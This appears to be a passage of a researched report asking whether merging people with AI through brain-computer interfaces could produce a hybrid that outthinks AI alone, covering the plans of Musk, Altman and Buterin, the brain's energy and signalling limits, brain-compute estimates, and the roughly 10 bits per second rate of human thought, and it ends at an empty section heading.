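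The comparison with the cortex has a different weakness. A cortex can't function without the rest of the brain, so it has to work with the limbic system, but an AI layer could run well on a computer with no brain attached. In Musk's picture, nearly all the intelligence would be in the AI layer, and the older layers would mainly supply desires. This might be a good way to keep AI working for people, but it gives little reason to expect the three layers together to out-think the AI layer alone.

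Musk has continued to promise a wide market for implants. Neuralink hopes to offer them to healthy people by 2030, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'*. For now its users are patients such as Noland Arbaugh, who in January 2024 became the first person to receive one. A surgical robot placed fine threads in his brain that read signals from the motor cortex, so that he can move a cursor by thinking. *The Merge*, a magazine profile by Vance, describes Arbaugh as having AI fused into his brain, but the implant does not yet provide the superintelligent layer.

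The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that people will connect the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to extra computing power in the cloud. In September 2026 he became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up that wants to build a BCI without surgery. *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Ultimately we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain." Kurzweil complains that phones slow down people's access to AI because they are outside the body. Subsense's users would inhale charged nanoparticles and wear a cap with magnetic coils to control the particles. The company has been experimenting on mice, and the cap it showed at the announcement was a non-working mock-up.

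Quicker access to AI would make a tight hybrid better than a loose one wherever the seconds spent taking out a phone and typing hold the person back. But an AI working alone doesn't have that delay.

### Altman's merge

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, uses the word "merge" more broadly. In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, he wrote that the merge had already begun, since phones tell people what to do and search engines decide what they think. He wrote that it might later involve electrodes in the brain, "or we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". In this report's terms, Altman's merge can be a loose or a tight hybrid.

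Altman called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because he wanted to avoid a conflict. He argued that if people and AI are separate species that both want to dominate the planet, they will fight over it, so they should be one team. The alternative he described was for humanity to be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control) and then fade away. His argument works even if the merged team thinks no better than the AI would alone, but it requires the AI to care about the people on the team, which friendship with a chatbot doesn't guarantee.

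Altman's public language has since become milder. On May 1, 2026, he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people", not "entities to replace them". Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, treats this as reassurance for people worried about their jobs. Torres contrasts it with 2016, when Altman said "I'd love that" about the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge, in which people upload their brains to the cloud.

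Merge Labs, the brain-computer interface company that Altman co-founded in a personal capacity, launched publicly in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. Chowdhry (2026), in *Merge Labs*, reports that the company ultimately aims to link brains with AI to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience".

Its founders explained the technical plan in an interview for Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. Electrodes detect only the neurons near them, and the most ambitious ones go a few millimeters into the brain. Ultrasound can reach many centimeters down and still pick out details about a tenth of a millimeter across. Merge Labs would give neurons proteins that make their activity easier for ultrasound to detect. Gene therapy would presumably deliver the proteins, but no existing therapy spreads widely enough through the brain.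 Alex Blania, another co-founder, said there was "still a lot of scientific risk" and that the work would probably take many years.

Blania also argued that a device of this kind is "equally important as AGI itself" because it makes AI meaningful to people and widens their experience of the world. A device could do both without helping anyone compete. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) describes a more competitive motive among Silicon Valley's entrepreneurs and investors, who expect that people will want to enhance their brains, and may even be compelled to, to benefit from very advanced AI.

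OpenAI expects AI to help with the link itself by inferring what people intend from limited and noisy signals. This could make a poor connection much more useful, as predictive text does for a clumsy typist. But the more the AI fills in, the less of the message comes from the person. If someone thinks vaguely of dinner and the AI orders their usual pizza, the person has supplied very little information and the AI has guessed most of the order.

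### Integration as a form of control

Saturnin Pugnet's manifesto *Phase Lock*, published in October 2026, takes the argument for a wider link between people and AI furthest. Pugnet describes a "bandwidth problem", in which AI keeps getting more capable while people still direct it through keyboards, screens and clicks. Pugnet distinguishes "alignment-by-control", which restricts the machine from outside, from "alignment-by-integration", which couples people's values and intentions to it directly. Pugnet argues that control may work for a few years but "only integration will last", and that people have a limited time to settle the terms before they are out of the loop for good.

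Pugnet gives BCIs three functions. They show how a brain works, which provides a blueprint for an AI with human values. They supply data from which an AI can learn what people want without inferring it from what they write and do. They also widen the link between mind and machine. Only the third function requires a hybrid. An AI company could study brains, train a model on the recordings and then run the model with nobody connected. If the training worked, the result might be a well-behaved unconstrained AI.

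The title comes from electronics and physics, where a phase-locked circuit follows the rhythm of a master reference. Pugnet writes that humanity and AI are about to lock together in this way. It matters which of them is the reference, because the AI would lose its speed if it had to follow the brain's rhythm, and the brain can't follow the AI's.

### A person in every step

In the 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Buterin proposed involving people more often in an AI's work. He pointed out that the usual AI image generator takes one instruction and does the rest itself. He suggested something more like an AI version of Photoshop, in which the artist and the AI take turns improving a draft. Buterin argued that human feedback at each step would also be safer, because people would have less reason to hand the high-level planning to the AI.

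Buterin thought that if someone eventually builds a superintelligence that thinks a thousand times faster than people, no group of humans using ordinary tools by hand will be able to compete with it. He therefore turned to brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which might cut each exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds.

Frequent human involvement could make the work better as well as safer. Suppose a plan has 1,000 steps and the AI makes a mistake at step 12. A person who notices it immediately saves the AI from building 988 more steps on it, whereas a person who sees only the finished plan may never find it. This works only if the person can follow the steps and can tell a mistake from a good idea they don't understand.

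At five seconds a step, the person also needs about 83 minutes to get through the plan. An implant that saved half a second of typing or clicking on each step would cut that to 75 minutes. The whole exchange could take milliseconds only if the person also decided in milliseconds, and a better link wouldn't make them decide faster.

A person can also take part in every step without contributing much to each. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) looks at drawing and writing with generative AI, and coins the word "midtention" for something between a person's own intention and a tool that extends it. The risks it considers include "creative atrophy and alienation". A writer who accepts the AI's suggested ending for every sentence has taken part in all of them, but the essay may be mostly the AI's.

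Hybrids appeal to Buterin and Pugnet mainly because people keep some say over what happens. That could make a hybrid well worth having even if it thinks a little worse than its own AI. It would still lose a comparison with the same AI working alone, and it may also lose to rivals that don't accept the same handicap.

### Communities of thinkers

Scientific communities are the best evidence that a narrow link doesn't prevent a larger intelligence. For centuries they have solved problems that none of their members could solve alone, although the members exchange little except speech, text and pictures. Clark and Chalmers suggest that the intellectual explosion in recent human evolution may owe as much to people thinking together through language as to any change inside their heads.

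A community can work with slow links between its members because they do most of their thinking separately and share only the results. A biologist may spend three years on an experiment that a colleague can read about in an hour. A remark that takes a few seconds can save months of work. Licklider expected the human partner to remember, for example, that somebody had done relevant work in 1947, and to have an idea of which journal it was in.

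This is a better model for a hybrid than Otto's notebook, at least where performance is concerned. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* separates the extended mind, which concerns what belongs to one person's thinking, from distributed cognition, which concerns how people and their tools coordinate a piece of work. We can see that a laboratory of 3,000 people found a particle, and that none of them could have found it alone, without deciding whose mind discovered it. In a passage quoted in *Enacting Media*, Clark makes a similar point about groups, describing reason as spreading across social and physical networks "whose collective computations exhibit their own special dynamics and properties".

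So the skeptic can't conclude that the whole is no cleverer than its parts just because little passes between the members. But a community that out-thinks each of its members doesn't need every one of them. A team of a hundred chemists and a ten-year-old will out-think the child and each of the chemists, but it would do so without the child too. To show that a person improves a hybrid, we have to show that the hybrid is cleverer than the rest of the team without that person, not just cleverer than the person.

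The rest of the team may also be a community. AI agents already work in large groups, and a company with one good model can run as many copies as its computers allow. The copies can divide up a problem, criticize each other's work and exchange written results much faster than people can read them. If the hybrid is a person and 50 copies of a model, the fair comparison is therefore with the same 50 copies without the person.

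Scientists have had different teachers and read different books, so one of them may see at once what the others have missed. Fifty copies of one model have all had the same training, so they are liable to share blind spots and agree with each other's mistakes. A person who joins them might be the only member with a different education. But a model from another company, which could work without rest, might also fill that role.

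## How much a brain inside a skull can compute

The skeptic's first premise was that nothing could make a living human brain think far faster or hold far more in mind. Some of the brain's limits come from physics and would be very hard to get around. Others come from the conditions in which humans evolved, and some of those conditions no longer apply.

### Birth, food and heat

An adult brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and contains about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its electrical signals. Birth is the obvious limit on its size, because a baby with a much bigger head might not fit through a pelvis shaped for walking upright. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* sets this limit aside because evolution or surgeons might get around it. Caesarean sections already bypass the birth canal.

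Food was another limit. The brain accounts for about 2 percent of a person's weight but about 20 percent of the energy the body uses at rest. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel told Scientific American that other great apes, whose brains have 20 to 40 billion neurons, may spend up to eight hours a day foraging. She believes our ancestors could evolve bigger brains only because cooking let them get more calories from the same food.

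Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, puts the brain's power use at 20 watts, or about 410 kilocalories a day. A large sandwich contains about that much energy, so a person with ready access to food could eat enough to power a second brain.

But neurons still work as if energy were scarce. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025), a neuron can fire up to about 500 times a second and would transmit the most information at about 250, but the average neuron fires only four times a second. The neuroscientist Zahid Padamsey explains that evolution favored the most information per unit of energy, which happens when neurons fire fewer than ten times a second.

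The brain also has no large reserve of unused capacity. Concentrating on a task uses only about 5 percent more energy than resting, because the brain is already busy regulating the body and anticipating what will happen next. In *You're a Dim Bulb*, Zimmer (2006) rejects the popular belief that people use only a tenth of their brains, and adds that the cortex gets only enough energy to power about 1 percent of its neurons at any moment.

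Nearly all of the brain's 20 watts ends up as heat, which the blood carries away. Without that cooling, the brain would warm by about one degree Celsius every four minutes. At 200 watts, it would warm that much every 25 seconds, so the blood would have to remove heat ten times as fast.

### Slow signals

*Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain* (van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues, 2023) measured how fast signals travel between brain regions by stimulating one spot and timing the response at another, using electrodes that surgeons had placed on the brains of 74 people with epilepsy. In adults, signals on long-distance routes traveled at about 3 to 6 meters per second, so they would take about 17 to 33 milliseconds to cover 10 centimeters.

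A signal in the brain can take 17 to 33 milliseconds to travel 10 centimeters. Light in an optical fiber, moving at about 200 million meters per second, covers that distance in half a nanosecond, which is more than 30 million times faster. In 17 to 33 milliseconds, the light could travel 3,300 to 6,700 kilometers, so two computers on opposite sides of the Atlantic can exchange a signal about as quickly as the front and back of one person's brain.

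Some axons, the long fibers that carry signals away from neurons, are faster. In *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* (2014), Liewald, Miller and colleagues used an electron microscope to examine long-distance axons from three donated human brains. Most were less than a micrometer (a thousandth of a millimeter) wide, but the widest was 9 micrometers. An axon that wide might carry signals at 30 meters per second, which would cut the 10-centimeter trip to about 3 milliseconds.

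Computer chips also switch much faster than neurons fire. A chip with a two-gigahertz clock ticks two billion times a second, four million times the maximum firing rate of a neuron, which is about 500 times a second. But each tick accomplishes very little and billions of neurons work at once, so the chip doesn't think four million times faster. The gap matters most when each step depends on the one before. If a neuron needs about 5 milliseconds to collect its inputs and pass on a signal, someone who recognizes a face in half a second has time for only about 100 steps in a row.

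### Bigger, faster or smaller

Doubling a brain's length, width and height would give it eight times the volume and room for many more neurons, but signals between distant regions would have to travel twice as far. To avoid longer delays, axons would have to carry signals twice as fast.

Many axons have a fatty insulating layer called myelin. In these, signal speed rises roughly in proportion to width, so a long axon that doubled in length would also need to double in width to carry signals end to end in the same time. Its volume would grow by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The original long axons would then fill the same share of the bigger brain as before, leaving no room for long connections to the extra neurons.

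Scientific American gives a less favorable rule: doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but speeds up its signals by only about 40 percent. That matches the theory for axons without myelin, where speed rises with the square root of width. Such an axon would need to be four times as wide to carry signals twice as fast, and if it were also twice as long, it would take up 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 times the volume. Liewald and colleagues cite a calculation that making delays in a human brain as short as those in a small brain would require an impossibly large volume.

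The brains of larger species save space by keeping most axons thin and connecting each neuron directly to a smaller share of the others, but signals take longer. Even so, wiring takes up a larger share of the volume. White matter, which is mainly axons, makes up 6 percent of a hedgehog's neocortex by volume and more than 40 percent of a human's. Cows are no smarter than mice, although their brains are over 100 times as large.

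Primates gain more neurons from a larger brain than rodents do, because most primate neurons stay small as the brain grows. A rodent brain scaled up to 86 billion neurons in the usual rodent pattern would weigh 45 kilograms. Humans already have the primate advantage, so it can't be added as an improvement.

Slow wiring may even be useful. Liewald and colleagues point out that a neuron receiving signals with a range of delays can respond to patterns spread over time. This might help a listener tell a "b" from a "p". If so, speeding up every axon equally could do some harm.

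Making the existing neurons fire more often would take too much energy. Even if signals accounted for only 2 of the brain's 20 watts, raising the average firing rate from 4 to 250 times a second would increase that to about 125 watts, more than the roughly 100 watts the whole body uses at rest. Wider axons with more myelin carry signals faster, but *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons* (2025) notes that such axons use much more energy even when idle.

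Smaller neurons would save space and shorten the distances signals travel, but they would be noisy. A neuron produces its signals with ion channels, proteins that act as gates for charged particles. Heat can make a gate open or close at random. This rarely matters when a neuron has many gates, but a thinner axon has room for fewer of them.

The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that axons become "impossibly noisy" at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometers (millionths of a millimeter). The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. The thinnest axon that Liewald and colleagues measured was 160 nanometers wide, so evolution seems to have shrunk axons about as far as it can. *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* found that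 simulated axons wider than 500 nanometers carry signals reliably.

Power is a problem at small sizes too. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* finds that modeled neuron parts less than 2 micrometers across fire spontaneously about 30 times a second. They also seem to have too little room for the mitochondria that would supply their energy.

Chip designers face similar trade-offs among noise, energy and size, but they can change the materials or fill another building with chips, while evolution has to modify existing neurons. Laughlin nevertheless doubts that brains have a hard limit comparable to the speed of light. He expects diminishing returns, which supports calling a brain's computing capacity "nearly fixed" rather than "fixed".

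### Counting the brain's operations

People often compare brains with computers in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, in the number format that computers use for decimals. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) investigated how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does. He consulted more than 30 experts for the report.

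The most common way to estimate the brain's computing power is to count the signals that cross synapses, the junctions between neurons. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives the cortex 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. At an average of four signals a second each, that makes 4 × 10¹⁴ to 4 × 10¹⁵ signals a second. If one operation is enough to reproduce the effect of each signal, the brain performs the equivalent of around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If it takes 100 operations per signal to capture everything that matters, the figure could reach 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

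Carlsmith found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible for matching the brain's performance. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10 percent. He also considered a physical limit, Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts allow at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

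These figures estimate how much computation would be enough, which may be more than the task needs. Carlsmith compares this to estimating how many bricks it takes to bridge a river by counting the bricks in an existing bridge. That many bricks would work, but a better design might use fewer.

Other estimates vary widely. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) estimates about 10¹⁷ operations a second, assuming that synapses carry 100 signals a second. With the more recent average of four signals a second, his method gives about 10¹⁶. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* also uses 10¹⁶ but acknowledges that the question has "no canonical answer". *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gets between 8.6 × 10¹⁶ and about 6 × 10¹⁸. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* (2015) collected published figures ranging from 10¹² to 10²⁸.

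Much of the disagreement is about which details of the brain a computer must simulate. Estimates are low if a single number can replace a synapse, but enormous if the computer must track molecules.

For comparison, Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations a second (FLOP/s) at the 16-bit precision common in AI. It draws up to 700 watts, or perhaps 1,400 with its share of the servers, networking and cooling. A one-gigawatt data center could therefore run about 700,000 of them, or 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Newer chips do more per watt, so the counts below are low for a new data center.

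| FLOP/s assumed for one brain | Where the figure comes from | Brains matched by one gigawatt of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Low end of Carlsmith's plausible range | 70 million |
| 10¹⁵ | Amount Carlsmith thinks is probably enough | 700,000 |
| 10¹⁶ | *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 70,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | High end of Carlsmith's plausible range | 7,000 |
| 6 × 10¹⁸ | High estimate in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | About 120 |

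One gigawatt would also power 50 million brains at 20 watts each. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it does about 70 times as much computation per watt as the H100s. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, it would be slightly less efficient than the chips.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a 2023 estimate that the world's AI hardware could produce at most 10²² FLOP/s. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, that equals ten million brains. Companies have installed much more hardware since then.

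The brain's energy advantage over computers has shrunk quickly. In 2006 Zimmer reported an estimate by Kwabena Boahen, a bioengineer at Stanford, that a computer as powerful as one brain would need a gigawatt. Boahen put the brain's rate at 10¹⁶ synaptic events a second. If one operation is enough for each event, ten H100s could now match that rate on about 14 kilowatts.

### What the count leaves out

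Hardware can be fast enough long before anyone knows how to use it. Carlsmith reports that the Fugaku supercomputer could already perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020, more than the top of his plausible range, but nobody had the software to make it do everything a person does. A computer also needs enough memory and must move data quickly enough to keep its processors busy.

Simulations of the roundworm *C. elegans* are also limited by a lack of knowledge about how its neurons work, not by computing power. The worm has about 300 neurons, and scientists published a map of their connections in 1986. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) says that consumer hardware can easily run a simulation of the worm. Yet a leading model from 2024 includes only 136 of the neurons and focuses on one zigzag style of crawling.

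The brain learns from little data. *Of artificial intelligence, machine learning, and the human brain* (Agoston, 2024) reports that a child needs about 3,000 times fewer words to learn a language than the three billion used to train an early language model. Newer models train on trillions of words, but they also learn much that no child knows.

But learning from less data doesn't guarantee a better result. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played about five million games of Go against itself in training, roughly 27 times as many as a person would play in 50 years at ten games a day. The training took three days, and the program then won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Needing less data is an advantage mainly when examples are scarce, as they might be for a new disease or a crisis that has happened only twice.

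Claims about the brain's energy efficiency also need care. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* concludes that the brain uses only 1.26 times the minimum power that Landauer's principle allows. That minimum, 2.37 watts, is enough to erase about 8 × 10²⁰ bits a second, or 800,000 for each operation in a 10¹⁵ FLOP/s brain. The result therefore depends on assuming that the brain does a huge amount of computation. Laughlin and colleagues had earlier estimated that synapses and cells use 100,000 to 100 million times the minimum, a figure Carlsmith cites.

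People with physically similar brains differ enormously in what they can do. The brains of the best and worst mathematicians in a city both run on about 20 watts. Training also changes what a brain can do. Someone who learns algebra can solve in a minute problems they couldn't solve before, with a brain no larger than it was. Physical limits constrain the speed and energy use of thinking more tightly than its quality.

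### How far biology could be raised

People with bigger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests, on average. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, which means that differences in volume account for about 6 percent (0.24 squared) of the variation in scores. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would score about 3.6 points higher on average, since IQ has a standard deviation of 15. The correlation doesn't show that enlarging a brain would raise IQ, because genes or childhood health might affect both brain size and IQ.

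The brain's connections may matter too. Scientific American describes a study by Edward Bullmore and collaborators in which, of 29 people, those with the fastest and most direct communication between brain regions had the best working memory. Nobody knows how to rewire an adult brain to make its communication this fast and direct.

Drugs act immediately, but their effects are small. In a 2020 meta-analysis by Carl Roberts and colleagues of healthy adults who were not short of sleep, methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved performance on mental tests by about 0.21 standard deviations and modafinil by about 0.12. On an IQ-style scale, those gains would be about three and two points. But improving performance on particular laboratory tasks isn't the same as raising general intelligence. Mild electrical stimulation through the scalp has produced inconsistent results in healthy people.

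Embryo selection could eventually do more. Parents using in vitro fertilization would test several embryos and implant the one with the highest predicted IQ. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos, using the genetic predictors of the time, would gain about 2.5 IQ points over an average embryo.

Better predictors would raise the gain, but only to a limit. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives a maximum of about 11.5 IQ points for choosing one embryo in ten. He assumes that the genetic differences among the embryos have a standard deviation of about 7.5 points, and the best of ten draws is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Repeating the selection over several generations of cells in a laboratory might give much larger gains, but it would require a reliable way to turn stem cells into eggs and sperm.

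Raising intelligence by gene editing is difficult because thousands of genetic variants influence it, nearly all of them very slightly. If a typical variant changed a test score by a tenth of a point, a ten-point gain would take about 100 successful edits in one embryo. Researchers would also have to know which variants cause higher scores and which merely accompany them.

These gains could still make research much faster if they gave many more people the abilities of today's best scientists. Large enough gains from repeated selection might even produce people cleverer than anyone alive now, whose brains would still run on about 20 watts. So the limits on neurons don't prove that human thinking has stopped improving in quality.

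Time is the bigger obstacle. A child from an embryo chosen at the end of 2026 would be born in 2027 and turn 25 in 2052. Even then the brain might not have reached full speed, since van Blooijs and colleagues found that signals keep getting faster until at least age 30. As Shulman pointed out, much of the variation in ability arises in early brain development, so adults probably can't get the same benefit by changing their genes.

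### Adding one brain to a data center

For someone alive now, the skeptic's first premise holds fairly well for both the brain's speed and the amount of information it can process. Training can help a person use that capacity better, and drugs can help a little, but neither will make neurons nearly as fast as a chip. The physics also supports Bostrom's remark in The Conversation that machines have much higher ultimate limits than any enhanced cortex.

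The brain's limits don't apply to the machine half of a hybrid. An airline pilot's muscles produce a few hundred watts at most, but the pilot can steer an aircraft whose engines produce tens of megawatts. Likewise, a person whose brain runs on 20 watts can choose the question for a one-gigawatt data center without limiting the data center to 20 watts.

The person doesn't add much raw computing power. If a brain computes at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, joining it to a data center with 700,000 H100s adds about as much as one more chip would. To make a noticeable difference, the person has to contribute something that another chip would not.

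## How much can pass between a person and a machine

The skeptic's second premise was that little information can pass in or out of a brain. Musk and Bostrom each accept a version of it, but Musk concludes that people need a faster link to machines, and Bostrom that they couldn't make much use of one. Which of them is right depends on where the bottleneck is. An implant could bypass a bottleneck in the fingers and throat, but if the bottleneck is deeper in the brain, someone with a perfect implant would still communicate about as fast as someone with a keyboard.

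### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) gathered measurements from most of a century of laboratory experiments, games and paid work, and concluded that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second.

One of their examples is a typist copying a handwritten manuscript. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or two a second. At five characters per word, that is ten keystrokes a second. If every letter were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits, but English is so predictable that a character carries only about one bit on average. Someone who has read "Happy birthd" learns almost nothing from the next two letters. The typist's throughput is therefore:

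2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

It is fair to give typists little credit for the predictable letters, even though they still have to hit the keys, because they rely on that predictability to type quickly. They slow down sharply when they copy random characters.

Slow fingers might still explain the result, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate seeing from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's Cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. At a competition in 2023, Tommy Cherry took 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds studying the cube. The cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, or 2⁶⁵, so taking in one of them means absorbing 65 bits, which Cherry did at 11.8 bits per second. If his hands had been the bottleneck, he would have spent nearly all his time moving them, rather than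 only a little more than half.

Memory contests give similar figures. A shuffled pack of cards can be in any of 52! orders, or about 2²²⁶. The 2018 record holder in Speed Cards memorized a pack in 12.74 seconds, which is nearly 18 bits per second. The record for random binary digits, 1,467 in five minutes, is only 4.9 bits per second.

These estimates are rough, and some are less reliable than they look. For Tetris, Zheng and Meister allow 36 possible placements per piece and three to four pieces a second, which gives between 16 and 21 bits per second, but they report about 7. Other methods give lower figures than theirs. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how uncertain a display was and how long people saw it. They estimated the capacity for deliberately selecting what to process at 3 to 4 bits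 per second.

### Reading and conversation

Zheng and Meister's table includes some higher rates, such as 28 to 45 bits per second for reading. They base this on the eye resting for 200 to 250 milliseconds at a time and taking in seven to nine letters. The estimate leaves out the time readers spend moving their eyes and rereading hard sentences. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an average reading speed of 238 words a minute for nonfiction, which is about 20 bits per second by the typist's rule.

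For speech, the usual figure is 39 bits per second, from a 2019 comparison of 17 languages by Christophe Coupé and colleagues. Speakers of faster languages pack less information into each syllable, so the rates are about equal. But this method takes little account of context. In *From "um" to "yeah"*, Bergey and DeDeo (2024) used a language model to estimate how surprising each word was, given more than half a minute of preceding conversation. "Protein" is a fairly rare word, but it is easy to predict at the end of a sentence about the health benefits of fish. Measured this way, English conversation carries about four bits per word and 13 bits per second. If people predict each other better than the model does, the true figure is lower.

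People can also exceed 10 bits per second in short bursts. In a 1956 experiment, viewers saw 16 line drawings for half a second, and most could name two of them. Picking two objects from a thousand familiar ones takes about 20 bits, so their rate over that half second was about 40 bits per second.

So the number depends on the task and how we count, and "tens of bits per second" might be a safer summary than "ten". The spread matters to an engineer designing an interface. People seem to take in text about twice as fast as the best typists can produce it, which suggests there is more room to improve sending than receiving.

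### A billion bits in

The senses work at a different scale. Zheng and Meister estimate that one cone, a light-sensitive cell used in daytime vision, can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the six million cones in an eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. The optic nerve, which has about a million fibers, carries at most 100 million bits per second. Xie and Alanwar cite a calculation, scaled up from guinea pigs, that gives 10 million.

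Even by the lowest estimate, a single eye sends the brain a million times as much information as the person acts on. Using the figure for the cones, the ratio is about 100 million. Meister told The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’* that nobody has a good explanation for the bottleneck. Psychologists often blame limited neural resources, but a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person acts on.

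Much of the gap arises because people do one thing at a time. The early visual system analyzes every part of a scene at once, but people at a party can follow only one conversation, and chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. People can, however, switch very quickly which few bits they use. A driver glancing from the mirror to the speedometer to the road takes something different from each.

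Musk wants Neuralink to let people communicate faster than their fingers allow. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would also communicate at about 10 bits per second through an implant, and suggest he use a telephone instead. They think people overestimate how much they have to express because they could think any one of a thousand thoughts in the next second, which feels like having all thousand ready to send.

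### Movement, and thoughts that nobody has measured

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the limit of 10 bits per second leaves out most of what the nervous system does. In Xie and Alanwar's summary of their argument, the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from tripping would give "a vastly higher bit rate".

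Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the answer, estimates that describing a person's changing posture takes about 465 bits per second. It considers 14 groups of joints, each in one of ten positions, updated ten times a second, which gives 14 × log₂ 10 × 10. This overstates how much a person chooses, because joints move together and most postures follow from the one before. But some of the variation certainly matters to the task, such as when a person slips on an icy step and has to catch themselves.

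This would help a hybrid with physical tasks. A surgeon operating a robot arm through a direct link might send far more than 10 useful bits per second, most of them without thinking. Whether it would help a hybrid reason is much less clear, because the corrections that keep someone upright contain no information about a proof or a tax return. Sauerbrei himself told The New York Times that he found the argument for a low rate "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

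A defender of hybrids could point to intuition, which is also unconscious, but intuition usually produces a short verdict that an ordinary link can easily carry. A doctor may sense that a patient is seriously ill before being able to say why, and can still tell the machine, "Something's wrong with her." An implant would add something only if it could read the evidence behind the verdict.

All measurements so far of how fast people convey information end with something a person does, such as pressing a key or naming a drawing. Even Twenty Questions, which Zheng and Meister use to estimate the speed of imagination, requires players to answer. A player thinks of a thing in a few seconds, and twenty yes-or-no answers can single it out from about a million. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts the low rate for behavior but points out that a faster internal stream of plans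 or meanings could still exist. Nobody has done the experiments that would show whether that stream exists or how large it is.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that nature seems to have built a speed limit into conscious thought, and that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it". He may well be right, but it is hard to be confident that the limit is permanent when nobody knows what causes it.

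A faster stream wouldn't necessarily make the person a better thinker either. In *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, the blogger mdserruya points out that bonobos have much the same eyes, ears and hands as we do, and differ mainly in how their brains are organized, so "a bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo." This is a good argument against expecting more channels to raise intelligence, but it leaves open whether people know things they lack the time to say.

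### What an implant records and what a person means

Jiang separates three quantities that people tend to run together under the word "bandwidth":

- **Interface capacity** is how much neural activity a device can record or stimulate.
- **Decodable information** is how much a computer can work out from the recording.
- **Confirmed expression** is what the person recognizes as their own message and is willing to stand behind.

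The third is much narrower than the second. Someone writing to a difficult boss may have several words in mind, including one they would never send. A good enough decoder might detect all of them, and also that the writer was tired, or was reaching for a cup and then changed their mind. This could help with prediction, but the writer hasn't said any of it. Jiang compares such a device to a side-channel probe, a tool for learning about a system from signals the system gives off incidentally.

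The best-documented speech implant shows how steeply the quantities fall. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man whom amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) has paralyzed and left with speech that is very hard to understand. He has 256 electrodes in the part of his cortex that controls speech. Laboratory systems of this kind typically sample each electrode 30,000 times a second at 16 bits, which would make about 120 million bits per second for all 256.

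As the man tries to speak, a computer estimates every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he is attempting, and a language model turns the sounds into words. English has about 40 such sounds, so even a free choice among them every 80 milliseconds would carry only about 66 bits per second. At home he averages 56 words a minute, or 4.7 bits per second by the typist's rule. After each sentence appears, he rates it and can correct it.

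More electrodes would still help him by reducing errors and effort. As Jiang argues, the signals for a slow message are scattered through a lot of noisy activity, and a richer recording makes them easier to find. But to raise the third quantity a hundredfold, he would also have to form and approve messages a hundred times as fast.

### The best results so far

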